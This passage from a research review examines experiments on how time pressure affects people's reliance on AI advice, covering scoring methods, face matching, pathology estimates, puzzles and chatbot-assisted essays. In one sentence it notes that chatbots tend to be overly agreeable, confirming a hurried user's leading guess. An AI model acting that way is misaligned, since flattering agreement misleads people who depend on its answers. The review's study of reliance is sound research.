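Suppose people can work out the answers to 60% of two-option questions and guess the rest, so they are right 80% of the time. When wrong advice contradicts a right answer, they keep 90% of the answers they worked out and half of the ones they guessed. RSR is then 80%. Under a deadline they can work out only 20% of the answers and guess the rest, so they are right 60% of the time. They still keep the same shares of worked-out and guessed answers, but RSR falls to 63% because most of their right answers are now guesses. By this score, overreliance has nearly doubled, from 20% to 37%.

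Whether these people rely on the AI more depends partly on what "rely" means. They defer to it more often, but they are no more willing to abandon something they know. One way to separate the two is to compare only first answers that people gave with the same confidence. Schemmer and colleagues collected a seven-point confidence rating with each answer.

RSR can also be based on very few answers. He and colleagues gave people batches of six questions, with wrong advice on two, so each person had at most two chances per batch to keep a right answer against wrong advice. About 4% of people will have no such chance in a batch if 80% of first answers are right, and about 16% will have none if 60% are right. Their RSR is zero divided by zero, so the researcher has to leave them out or fill in a value. Leaving them out mostly removes people who did badly under the deadline, which makes the group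 look better than it was.

### What a first answer costs

The switch fraction, the weight of advice, RAIR and RSR all require people to answer once before they see the advice, and asking for that first answer changes how they treat the advice. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that someone who has already worked through the task is mentally prepared for the advice and may cling to their own answer. They think this could be why people in their experiment rarely took correct advice. Those who saw no explanations took it in only 30% of the cases where their first answer was wrong.

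In *AI-Assisted Decision-making* (2022), Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues object that experimenters usually make people answer on their own before showing them the AI's answer, whereas in practice people often see the AI's answer straight away.

Researchers can estimate the missing answer instead of asking for it. Schemmer and colleagues suggest collecting answers from people who work without AI and using them to simulate what someone in an AI-before experiment would have answered alone. Tejeda and colleagues treat reliance as a hidden strategy and infer it with a statistical model.

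A study of deadlines would need unaided answers from people under the same time pressure. A simulation built from unhurried answers would predict that a person could have solved a question they had no time to solve, and the researcher would then blame the AI for the mistake.

### Why chatbots are harder to score

All of these scores depend on the AI giving a recommendation that the person either accepts or rejects. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that conversations with chatbots seldom work that way. Someone writing a report might ask for an outline, rewrite half of it, ask for a better opening and then keep the chatbot's argument but none of its wording. This person didn't accept the advice at any single moment. They also have no first answer that can be separated from the chatbot's contribution, because their own ideas went into their questions and came back in its replies. People can also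 accept one sentence and reject the next, or agree with an argument while rejecting the recommendation it supports.

Some studies avoid this problem by reducing the conversation to one answer. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* identifies ChatGPT's final recommendation in each transcript and scores reliance as the share of trials where the student's final answer matches it. This score is the agreement fraction, so it includes accidental matches. The study's main sign of harmful reliance is a final answer that matches a wrong recommendation, which includes students whose first answer was already the same. The study also records first answers and codes changes of mind separately, so a reader could in principle identify these students.

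Conversations add another difficulty because the chatbot's recommendation may come from the person. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that chatbots tend to be overly agreeable. A student in a hurry might type "it's B, isn't it?" and get a yes. Their final answer then matches the recommendation, even though they had chosen it before asking.

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, avoid accidental matches by never asking participants for an answer. Participants saw a question, such as what the capital of Kiribati is, and only the opening words of a chatbot's reply, such as "I think it's". They then chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer themselves. They relied on confidently worded replies about 65% of the time. The experimenters used the 60 hardest geography questions from a trivia site to encourage people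 to rely on the chatbot instead of their own knowledge.

In this design, though, the alternative to relying on the chatbot is looking something up. A deadline would leave less time for that, so the reliance rate could rise even if nobody thought better of the chatbot. Nobody gives an answer, so there is also no unaided error rate to subtract.

For longer texts, Ibrahim and colleagues propose measuring edit distance, roughly the number of changes needed to turn one text into another, adjusted for length. A final text close to the chatbot's draft would indicate heavy reliance. But hurried people edit everything less, including their own drafts, so a small distance may only reflect time pressure. The same caution applies to scores for how much of the work people hand over to a chatbot.

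Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest judging reliance by its outcome, so that someone overrelies when they rely on a chatbot and don't achieve what they wanted. By that definition, a person who relies on a chatbot and misses a deadline they would have missed anyway has overrelied. Their definition of underreliance is stricter because it requires that relying on the chatbot would have been the only way to succeed. Adding a similar condition to overreliance, that the person would have succeeded without the chatbot, would exclude failures caused by the deadline alone.

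Researchers can score reliance simply by counting how many planted errors survive in the final text, but excess adoption does little to correct this score for time pressure. In the summarising task that Liu and colleagues set, someone working without a chatbot would almost never write that sneezing flushes out "cells". The unaided error rate is therefore close to zero, and subtracting it removes almost nothing, even if people missed the error only because they were in a hurry. A more useful comparison group would get the same flawed summary under the same deadline but believe that a person had written it.

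## Time-limit experiments with single AI recommendations

When an AI gives one recommendation per question, researchers can at least tell whether a person's final answer matches it. Several teams have added time limits to such tasks, and their results conflict. One reason is that a "time limit" may apply to viewing the material, answering a question or completing the whole session.

### More changes of mind, but no clear rise in accepted errors

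Passport officers sometimes compare a traveller with a photograph while a face-recognition system gives a verdict. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) tested a simplified version of this task in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*. Their 129 American participants saw each pair of faces for two, five or ten seconds. After the faces disappeared, participants said whether the pair showed the same person, saw the system's verdict and gave a final answer. Neither answer had a time limit, but participants never saw the faces again.

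Each person judged 78 pairs, 26 at each viewing time. The system's verdicts were simulated. They were correct 92.3% of the time, and participants knew this figure. The system made six errors, two at each viewing time, on pairs that a real face-recognition network had classified correctly by only a small margin.

| Viewing time | First answers correct | Final answers correct | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
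| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% |

The system helped most when people had seen the faces only briefly. It raised accuracy by about 15 points at two seconds and 12 points at ten, a statistically significant difference. People would have scored 92.3% by copying every one of the system's verdicts, but they did much worse than that at every viewing time.

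The title of the paper refers to the last column, which shows that people changed their answers more often after a shorter look. But Hua and colleagues note that their first answers also disagreed with the system more often. The published averages suggest that people disagreed with the system on about 36% of pairs at two seconds and 32% at ten, and changed their answers in roughly half of those disagreements at both time limits. This estimate is too imprecise to rule out a small increase in people's readiness to defer, but most of the extra changes seem to come from the extra disagreements.

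On the pairs that the system got wrong, its verdict made people less accurate at every viewing time. Accuracy fell by 44% of its initial level at two seconds, 45% at five and 31% at ten. Hua and colleagues had predicted that people under more time pressure would accept more of the system's errors. Accuracy did fall more at the two shorter times, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.29). With only two such pairs per viewing time, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. An earlier experiment by the same team, with easier faces, also found a non-significant pattern in the predicted direction.

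Participants also rated their confidence. Those who described their first answer as a guess changed it about 30% of the time when the system was right and 33% when the system was wrong. Those who said "definitely" changed their answer 7% of the time in both cases. People seem to have decided mostly by how sure they were, which is understandable, since they had nothing left to check the verdict against.

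Participants could not look at the faces again once the advice arrived, however long they had first viewed them. A shorter viewing time gave them less information for judging the advice, but it did not change their opportunity to check it against the faces. If deadlines increase overreliance mainly by cutting checking short, this experiment would not detect it.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern among pathologists who could still see their material. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, 28 people who work in pathology estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and again two weeks later with an AI's estimates on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The image blurred after three quarters of that time, but people could still enter an answer after the countdown ended. The study used a real AI, which was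 accurate on about half the images and often far off on the rest.

The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum that one kind of DNA test requires. A wrong AI estimate turned a correct judgement into an incorrect one in 19 of 280 cases with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. With so few cases, the data would be compatible with a rise or fall of about four percentage points even if every estimate were independent, which is large compared with a base rate of 7%. The mistakes made under the countdown were also bigger. They were off by 28 points on average, compared with 19 without it.

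Rosbach and colleagues found a significant rise in the weight that people gave the AI, from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it. However, their version of the weight of advice ignores the direction in which people move. Suppose a pathologist first estimates 40%, the AI estimates 60%, and two weeks later the pathologist ignores the AI and estimates 30%. The pathologist has moved away from the AI but still scores 0.25. Working alone, participants were less accurate under the countdown, with an average error of 15.3 points instead of 13.6. If their hurried estimates also varied more from one round to the next, the score could have risen without any extra influence from the AI.

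A regression that takes direction into account gave a similar result. The AI's estimate had a coefficient of 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it, while the coefficient for the person's own earlier estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. Noise could contribute here too. A hasty first estimate poorly predicts what the same person will say two weeks later, so the regression may assign more weight to the AI's estimate, because it and the person's later estimate are both related to the true percentage.

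The most detailed work on hurried experts comes from a single experiment with 28 people, reported in both *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) and *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024). The second paper looks at cases where the pathologist and the AI had both erred in the same direction. Pathologists gave the AI more weight when its estimate was close to their own earlier mistake. The countdown seemed to weaken that tendency, although hurried pathologists relied on the AI more overall.

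### More accepted errors and more benefit from the AI

Swaroop and colleagues found a clearer rise in accepted errors. Participants solved puzzles in which they chose one of five medicines for a sick alien by applying a list of rules to its symptoms. Each puzzle had a sixty-second countdown that participants could overrun. One medicine was best, a second worked less well and the other three were wrong. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the second-best 20% and a wrong one 20%, and gave a short reason. Swaroop and colleagues measured overreliance as the share of second-best or wrong recommendations that matched the participant's answer.

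In their second experiment, they assigned 316 people to work with or without timers for a single twenty-minute session. The scores below give one point for the best medicine and half a point for the second-best.

| | No timer | Timer |
|---|---|---|
| Average score without AI | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Average score, AI-before | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Seconds per puzzle without AI | 86 | 44 |
| Seconds per puzzle, AI-before | 76 | 41 |
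| Overreliance, AI-before | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Overreliance, AI-after | 0.36 | 0.44 |

With AI-before advice, the timer significantly raised overreliance, by 18 points. It also roughly doubled the AI's benefit, from 11 points (0.77 with the AI against 0.66 without it) to 23 (0.74 against 0.51). The scores suggest that the AI was more useful to people in a hurry, although the overreliance figures alone would suggest that it was more dangerous to them. A person who copied every recommendation would have had the maximum overreliance but an average score of 0.70, far above the 0.51 that hurried people averaged alone.

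Some of the rise in overreliance may be accidental matches, since the measure does not subtract the unaided error rate. The number of accidental matches depends on which mistakes hurried people made. If the 15-point drop in the unaided score came entirely from people switching from the best medicine to the second-best, 30% of their answers must have changed, because each change lowers the score by half a point. Half of the AI's bad recommendations were for the second-best medicine, so accidental matches would rise by 15 points, nearly the whole increase in overreliance. If people chose among the three wrong medicines at random, accidental matches would rise by only 2.5 points.

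Someone in a hurry is likely to choose the second-best medicine. It treats some of the symptoms, so a person who stops at the first medicine that works will often pick it. Swaroop and colleagues included it partly because people can verify that it works without noticing that another works better. A person who accepts it on the AI's recommendation may therefore have done some checking but stopped too soon.

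Accidental matches probably don't explain everything. People in the AI-after group had the same kind of timer but matched only 44% of the bad recommendations, compared with 59% in the AI-before group. A third group, who randomly got AI-before advice, AI-after advice or no advice for each puzzle, also matched 44%. If the timer had merely made everyone worse at puzzles, the groups' rates should have been closer. The AI-before group worked faster than the other two, plausibly because they saw the recommendation from the start. The timer probably made people depend more on advice that came with the puzzle, but by less than 18 points.

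In the first experiment, 159 people worked four five-minute shifts, alternating between shifts with and without a timer. Overreliance on AI-before advice was 0.56 with the timer and 0.51 without it, which was not a significant difference. People who had worked with the timer kept up much the same pace after it was removed, so their later shifts without a timer did not fairly represent unhurried work. Swaroop and colleagues ran the second experiment to avoid this carry-over.

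In both experiments, people who overrelied in the first half tended to do so in the second. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that overreliance may be a stable trait. The consistency could also partly reflect skill, because people who are bad at the puzzles will match more of the AI's mistakes by accident in both halves. The paper also reports that people who overrelied more answered faster, but this result is unreliable because the printed correlation of −0.04 is far too weak to produce the reported p-value of 0.0008 in a sample of this size.

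### Time before the advice and time after it

A deadline in an AI-after experiment can shorten the time people have to form their own answer or the time they have to reconsider it. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, varied the two separately. The effect of the time before the first answer depended on the task. Having less time for the final decision made people less likely to follow the AI.

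Changing an answer takes time. Someone who has just answered "same person" and has three seconds to respond to an AI recommendation of "different" will find it easier to keep that answer. With another ten seconds, they might think about why the recommendation differs and decide that it is right. Cao and colleagues found that people generally tended to stay with their first responses.

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI support in emergency medicine, suggests that anchoring could explain such results. Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees. Moving away from that answer takes effort, and people under time pressure may stop adjusting early. A deadline should therefore increase reliance on the AI in an AI-before design, where the AI's answer comes first, but a deadline on the second stage of an AI-after design should reduce reliance, because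 people start from their own answer. Rastogi and colleagues (2022) found evidence consistent with the AI-before prediction in an experiment on predicting students' performance. Participants saw the AI's prediction at the start, and having more time helped them move away from it.

The pathologists fit as well, even though they gave their own estimates first and still moved towards the AI under the countdown. By then their estimates were two weeks old, and they had looked at 19 other images in the meantime. When they returned, the AI's estimate was on the screen beside the image, so the second round was an AI-before task as far as anchoring is concerned.

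In the second experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, the AI-after group had 60 seconds to give a first answer and 20 to revise it, so they were under time pressure at both stages. If hurrying the first stage makes people less sure of their answers and hurrying the second makes them keep those answers, the effects would partly cancel. That could be why overreliance rose by only eight points in this group, compared with 18 in the AI-before group. Swaroop and colleagues did not vary the pressure at each stage separately, and they say the result probably depends on how much pressure people felt at each. Hua and colleagues put time pressure only on the first stage, which should have left people free to change their minds.

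A finding that "time pressure reduced reliance" may therefore show only that people need time to give up an answer they have already committed to. It would be weak evidence about how time pressure affects a doctor who sees the AI's suggestion as soon as the scan opens.

### Rushing with time to spare

People often hurry more than a time limit requires. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith asked 302 people to judge whether 24 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI's verdict. For eight reviews, each correct answer earned fifty cents. For another eight, each wrong answer also cost eighty cents. For the remaining eight, people earned the fifty cents only if they answered correctly within thirty seconds, and a timer was shown on the screen.

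Without the time limit, people took about 30 seconds per review. The limit allowed the average person that much time, but people took only 20 seconds. Similarly, Swaroop and colleagues' AI-before group spent 41 seconds on puzzles with a recommended time of 60. That group could treat more aliens by working faster, whereas the reviewers only finished the study sooner. Haduong and Smith attribute the reviewers' worse performance to rushing.

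A third of the participants saw no explanation for the AI's verdict, a third saw the review with the most influential words highlighted, and a third read a short justification from ChatGPT. With either kind of explanation, both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance fell under the time limit, so participants corrected fewer of their own mistakes when the AI was right and gave up more right answers when it was wrong. The drops were significant only for the ChatGPT justifications.

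The scores suggest that hurried people became worse at choosing which advice to follow. Haduong and Smith conclude that stress made people rely more on the AI, and one participant did write of the timed reviews, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it." But if people in general had followed the AI more often, they would also have taken more of its good advice, and relative AI reliance would have risen instead of falling. Without a time limit, the generated justifications had improved both scores, so perhaps people under the limit didn't read them properly.

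Each of these scores was based on roughly two answers. Under each arrangement, a person saw four right verdicts and four wrong ones, and about half of them agreed with what the person had already said, because first answers were little better than guesses. When Haduong and Smith analysed all the answers with a statistical model, pressure was clearly associated with lower self-reliance but not with any change in relative AI reliance.

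The threat of losing money instead made people spend 40% longer on their first answers and 10% longer considering the advice, but their accuracy barely changed. Self-reliance fell by 6% among people who saw no explanation and by 8% among those who saw a generated one. Extra time on the advice therefore doesn't show that people evaluated it well. As with the large rewards in Nairobi, extra effort did little to help people who didn't know how to solve the problem.

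Haduong and Smith also made the AI unusually inaccurate by choosing reviews so that it was wrong on half of them, although the underlying model was 86% accurate. Relying on it more under time pressure could not improve participants' accuracy on average and would have been harmful, whereas Hua's participants would have gained from following their AI every time.

### Kinds of time pressure

A ten-second limit was the low-pressure condition in experiments with faces and luggage but the high-pressure condition in one with pathologists. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (2025) used fifteen seconds for low pressure and four for high. According to research that Hua and colleagues cite, people without a time limit match a pair of faces in five or six seconds, so a ten-second limit hardly restricts them. Rosbach and colleagues set their limit at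 the average time of the fastest person in a pilot test, so it was short for almost everyone.

The limits also differ in what people lose when the time runs out.

| Kind of pressure | Used by | What people lose when time runs out | Likely effect on reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short viewing | Hua and colleagues | Sight of the material | Weaker first answers, so more disagreement with an accurate AI |
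| Response deadline | Rieger and colleagues | The chance to answer | Following the AI becomes the quickest way to answer in time |
| Visible timer that people can overrun | Swaroop and colleagues; Haduong and Smith; Rosbach and colleagues | A bonus, a clear view or nothing | People hurry more than they need to |
| Total budget | Swaroop and colleagues, along with the timer | Time for later questions | Accepting one answer frees time for others |

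In the luggage experiment, people saw each X-ray through a small window that they moved with the mouse, which let Rieger and colleagues measure how much of the bag they had searched. When a bag contained no weapon, people searched less of it if they had a strict deadline of five seconds instead of ten. They also searched less if they had the warning aid. As with accuracy, neither the shorter deadline nor the aid made the other's effect detectably larger.

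That result may depend on the luggage aid's modest accuracy. Hua and colleagues describe an experiment by Rieger and Manzey in which people searched medical X-rays with a highly reliable aid. Under time pressure, people with the aid searched less of the images, and the aid offset the harm that time pressure did to their performance. The two results are compatible because following an aid in a hurry makes more sense when the aid is usually right.

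A strict deadline also needs a rule for people who don't answer in time. Rieger and colleagues told participants that a missing answer counted as "no threat". The aid made nine errors in each block of sixty bags, and eight of them were false alarms. Anyone who ran out of time on one of those eight was scored as if they had correctly rejected the aid's advice. A deadline can therefore reduce measured overreliance by stopping people from finishing. If the aid had mostly missed weapons instead, the same rule would have increased measured overreliance.

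Timers that people can overrun avoid this problem because everyone gives an answer, but the pressure then depends on how people react to the clock. Some may ignore it, while others finish with a third of the time left. The average then hides the difference between people who were in a hurry and people who were not.

Short viewing times, response deadlines and timers for each question also make saved time less valuable than it is in most jobs. In the face-matching experiment, accepting the system's verdict saved no viewing time, because the faces had already disappeared. Under a strict deadline of ten seconds per bag, someone who decides in three cannot spend the other seven on a harder bag. But with a total budget of 260 seconds for 26 pairs of faces, a person could spend three seconds on each of the 13 pairs that looked obvious, accept the system's verdict on those, and have 17 seconds for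 each of the others. People might then accept more advice without checking it and still get more answers right.

Hua and colleagues cite earlier research in which an overall time limit did more harm than a limit on each trial, even though the flexibility of a total budget should make it easier to work under. Perhaps people pace themselves badly. Swaroop and colleagues put a countdown on each puzzle because they expected that people with only an overall clock would relax at the start and feel increasing pressure towards the end. If so, reliance could rise during a session, and an average over the whole session would not show the change.

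A time budget for a whole set of tasks is closer to most real work than a limit on each task. Hua and colleagues mention target times of 40 to 70 seconds per passenger at passport control, but an officer who falls behind with one traveller can make up the time on the next. Rosbach and colleagues make the same point about pathologists, whose deadlines depend on the number of specimens waiting rather than a limit on each one. The experiment by Swaroop and colleagues comes closest to these conditions, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a budget, because both groups had twenty minutes and only one could see the time running down.

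## Time-limit experiments with chatbots

People can choose whether and when to ask a chatbot for help during a task, so a deadline can change those choices as well as what they do with the reply. Two experiments from 2026 tested this. One used essays and a chatbot with no planted errors, and the other used puzzles and a chatbot that was wrong about half the time.

### Ten or thirty minutes to write an essay

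Zhi and colleagues asked 393 Americans to imagine they sat on a city council. In the scenario, a company had contaminated the local water and was offering to deal with the problem if the city dropped its lawsuits and gave up any future claims. Participants had to decide whether to accept the offer and explain their reasoning in an essay, using only the seven documents provided. These included a leaked estimate of the cleanup costs, a campaign group's pamphlet and an irrelevant interview with the company's founder.

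About half of the participants had ten minutes and the rest had thirty. In a pilot test without a limit, people took twenty minutes on average. The experimenters also randomly gave people a chatbot for the first third of the time, the whole time, the final third or not at all. The chatbot had the text of all seven documents.

An essay earned one point for each argument from a prepared list of valid arguments, each reference to a document and each explicit judgement of a source's trustworthiness. It lost a point for each fabrication, writing error or repeated argument. A language model graded the essays, and its scores agreed reasonably well with those of a researcher who graded 100 participants' work by hand. After writing their essays, participants summarised as many of the seven documents as they could remember.

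| Chatbot available | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | Documents recalled, 10 minutes | Documents recalled, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 1.96 | 2.23 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 1.85 | 2.03 |
| Final third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 1.94 | 2.56 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 2.11 | 2.99 |

People who had the chatbot early scored about one point more than people who never had it when given ten minutes, and 1.25 points less when given thirty. The overall interaction between time and access was highly significant (p < 0.001), but with ten minutes the early and continuous groups significantly outscored only the late group, and with thirty minutes no two groups differed significantly. The evidence for the reversal is stronger than the evidence for either gap alone, because the two gaps differ by 2.3 points, about 2.7 times the standard error of that difference,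 calculated from the published figures.

The late group did worst under the ten-minute limit, even though they worked under the same conditions as people with no chatbot until they got access to it for the last three minutes and twenty seconds. The difference between these two groups could be due to chance, or the late group may have held back while waiting for the chatbot and then lost writing time using it. In the late group, 38% said they had made little or no use of the chatbot.

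When given thirty minutes, people with late access to the chatbot made about as many valid arguments as people without it, but their essays were less one-sided, a benefit that the essay score doesn't capture. Eight of them had argued only against the company's offer until the chatbot became available, and then added an average of two arguments in favour of the offer.

The ten-minute groups all remembered about two documents. With thirty minutes, people without a chatbot remembered three, while those who had one throughout still remembered two, a significant difference. Those who had one throughout were also worse at judging which sources were trustworthy (34% correct, compared with 44%).

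### What the groups without a chatbot add

The shorter limit lowered scores by 3.0 points, or about half, among people without a chatbot, and by 1.2 points, or about a quarter, among people who had one throughout. If everyone had had the chatbot, the researchers would have seen only the 1.2-point drop and might have attributed it to careless reliance, without learning that the deadline lowers scores more when people work alone.

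Zhi and colleagues also show that extra time helped people much less if they had the chatbot from the start. They suggest that its early replies anchored people. As evidence, they count the arguments in each essay that the chatbot had not also made. With thirty minutes instead of ten, this number rose by 2.1 among people without a chatbot but by only 0.07 among people who had one throughout. However, the chatbot made almost twice as many valid arguments in the longer sessions (6.7 instead of 3.5), which left fewer that could count as the person's own.

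People may also have stopped working on the essay when it seemed good enough. They received fixed pay, could not finish early and did not know that anyone was assessing their critical thinking. Someone with a decent essay after fifteen minutes had little reason to look for a fifth argument. People without a chatbot had the same incentives, but they had to read the documents before writing and may have found more arguments in them.

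These results do not measure whether people accept false answers. The experimenters did not make the chatbot err, and in their own tests they never found it misrepresenting a document. The lower scores with thirty minutes can occur even when everything the chatbot writes is true. Not all of the gain with ten minutes reflects better reasoning. The early group made 0.7 more valid arguments than the group without a chatbot, so about a third of its one-point lead came from references, source judgements or fewer penalties, possibly including penalties for typing errors.

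### Puzzles with a chatbot that is often wrong

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, did plant errors in the AI's answers. Across three experiments with 1,372 people, they tested for cognitive surrender, their term for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of relying on one's own intuition or deliberation. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over a limited part of a task, as with a calculator, but stays in charge of the reasoning. Their theory adds AI as a "System 3" to the fast and slow thinking of dual-process theory.

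Participants solved seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, the source of the lily pad problem. Most participants had an optional ChatGPT assistant on the screen. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on about half of the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer on the rest, with a short explanation each time.

In Study 1, the 121 people who worked without the assistant got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Another 238 people, who had access to it, got 71.0% right when it was set to be correct and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on only about half of the puzzles. When they did consult it and it was wrong, they gave its answer 79.8% of the time. People with access were more confident than those without (77% compared with 65%).

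The 79.8% figure overstates the assistant's influence, because many people give the tempting answer without any help. Access was random, so the accuracy figures can be used to correct for this. A wrong assistant lowered accuracy by 14.3 points across all puzzles, and people consulted it on 52.8% of them. If it affected only those puzzles, each consultation lowered the chance of a right answer by a net 27 points or so (14.3 divided by 0.528). Under the better-alone definition, overreliance would therefore be about 27%, or roughly a third of the acceptance rate.

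### A thirty-second limit

In Study 2, Shaw and Nave gave 228 people thirty seconds for each puzzle, the same limit that Bilancini and colleagues used, and gave 257 people no limit. Everyone had the assistant for six puzzles and worked alone on one more, placed at random among them. Shaw and Nave counted unanswered puzzles as wrong. They report accuracy with right and wrong advice for the 315 people who consulted the assistant at least twice.

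| | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without the assistant | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Correct when the assistant was right (frequent users) | 80.0% | 71.3% |
| Correct when the assistant was wrong (frequent users) | 20.4% | 12.1% |
| Puzzles on which people consulted the assistant | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Right advice followed | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Wrong advice followed | 74.6% | 72.3% |

The time limit lowered accuracy in every case Shaw and Nave measured, but it did not make people more likely to follow wrong advice. Wrong advice lowered frequent users' accuracy by about 26 points without the limit and 20 points with it, relative to the puzzle without the assistant. This comparison is rough because people chose how often to consult the assistant. When Shaw and Nave pooled all participants from the three experiments, time pressure lowered accuracy by 13.5 points without the assistant, 13.5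 when it was right and 11.3 when it was wrong. On these figures, the time limit did not moderate the harm from wrong advice.

People under the limit followed right advice less often, though the drop was not reliably different from the change for wrong advice (p = 0.10). They may simply have run short of time, because they had thirty seconds to read the puzzle, type a question, wait for the reply, read it and enter an answer. Someone who typed the first number that came to mind would usually contradict right advice but often match wrong advice, because the experimenters had used the tempting answer as the wrong advice. The rate of following wrong advice stayed stable, but it may include more accidental matches under the limit.

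Shaw and Nave nevertheless report in their pooled analysis that time pressure increased surrender, with an odds ratio of 3.19 (p = 0.044). This ratio compares people who followed wrong advice with people who rejected it and then solved the puzzle. It leaves out anyone who rejected the advice and still got the puzzle wrong. The published shares imply that following rose only from about 76% to 80% under time pressure, while successful rejections fell from about 18% to 6% and unsuccessful ones rose from about 6% to 14%. (The 80% is higher than the 72.3% in Study 2, perhaps because the two analyses treat unanswered puzzles differently.)

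People followed the advice about four times as often as they successfully rejected it without time pressure, and thirteen times as often with it. But if unsuccessful rejections also count, the ratio rises only from about three to about four. Most of the reported increase in surrender comes from hurried people who rejected the advice and then failed to solve the puzzle themselves.

### Payment and feedback

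In Study 3, 238 people earned twenty cents and a ticket for a twenty-dollar lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. Another 212 got neither the bonuses nor the feedback. The group with bonuses and feedback rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the other group, and followed correct advice slightly more often (92.2% compared with 87.6%).

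| | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without the assistant | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Correct when the assistant was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct when the assistant was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

The rejection rates support Shaw and Nave's conclusion that pay and feedback reduce surrender but do not eliminate it. Accuracy, however, improved more on the puzzle people solved alone than on puzzles where the assistant was wrong. People with pay and feedback scored 19 points lower when the assistant was wrong than when they worked alone, compared with 12 points lower without pay and feedback. As a share of unaided accuracy, the loss was almost the same (29% and 28%). Each person solved only one puzzle alone, which is too little to show that the harm grew, but nothing in these figures suggests that it shrank. Because the same people got both pay and feedback, the experiment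 cannot show which of the two mattered.

### Surrender or sensible deference

Shaw and Nave make a good case that people stop evaluating once an AI has answered. Their participants could have solved nearly half of the puzzles alone, without special knowledge. For example, if lily pads double in area every day and cover half the lake on day 24, it takes seconds to see that they cover all of it on day 25. Yet people accepted most of the wrong answers, and they did worse than people with no assistant while feeling more confident. In Study 1, their confidence did not fall significantly as they encountered more errors. Even participants who were paid for accuracy and told about every mistake accepted more than half of the wrong answers. People who trusted AI more followed more wrong advice in Study 1, and people who scored higher on a test of fluid intelligence followed less.

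Alternatively, people may have sensibly deferred to an assistant they had reason to think was reliable. Nobody told them that hidden instructions would make it wrong half the time. Someone who expects to solve 46% of the puzzles alone and believes the assistant solves 90% should copy its answers unless checking them is easy. Even at the true error rate, copying every answer would have scored about 50%. In Study 1, people with the assistant averaged 51% across right and wrong advice, and people without it averaged 46%. Under the thirty-second limit, copying every answer would have beaten working alone by 17 points.

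Shaw and Nave accept part of this, writing that surrender is "not inherently irrational" and may be optimal when the AI is more accurate than the person. But surrender must then refer to how people reach an answer, and the experiments classify people only by the answer they give. A participant who tried to check wrong advice but made a mistake counts as having surrendered. One who rejected the advice and solved the puzzle counts as having offloaded, even though the assistant contributed nothing to the solution.

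If people rely on an assistant because they believe it is accurate, they should rely on it less after seeing it make errors. Shaw and Nave predict this, and in Study 3 the rejection rate doubled. It could hardly have reached 100%, because someone who consulted the assistant on half of the six puzzles would have seen only one or two wrong answers, and the first came before any feedback could reveal the error.

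*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) gave people more chance to learn. Participants discussed five questions with a chatbot that argued for the right answer always, half the time or never. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, the consistently right chatbot persuaded them 67% of the time and the consistently wrong one 21%. Reliance started high and fell as participants saw evidence of errors, which is consistent with people starting with a favourable opinion of AI and revising it.

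Without feedback, however, the consistently wrong chatbot persuaded people 48% of the time and the consistently right one 38%. People apparently couldn't tell the two apart in conversations of up to five minutes. The questions were hard (people in a pretest picked the right answer from two options 47% of the time), so many participants probably couldn't have checked the arguments however hard they tried.

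The closest thing to published criticism of Shaw and Nave is *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026). They point out that following AI advice is usually rational, so a decline in independent judgement may be an efficient division of labour. They also object that Shaw and Nave never measured whether people would decline to answer. Their own five experiments asked about small visual details in films, and the AI almost always got these questions wrong. In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the questions without AI and 6% with it. In the third, access to AI cut correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised confidence from 30 to 76 on a hundred-point scale.

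Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation cannot explain these results, since the advice was usually wrong. I don't think that follows, because whether it was sensible to delegate depends on what participants had reason to believe. If a chatbot can correctly describe the plots of most films, users have little reason to expect it to get the colour of a team's uniform wrong. Participants became somewhat more careful when they could gain or lose ten cents on each question. They asked for advice on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and correct answers rose from 10% to 17%.

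Other researchers have adopted the term "surrender" with less reservation. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) interprets a decline in what students retain from maths problems as large-scale surrender. But students who decided their homework wasn't worth the time would also finish faster and learn less. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also keeps the distinction between surrender and offloading, and notes that Shaw and Nave did not test whether an AI's human-like qualities cause surrender.

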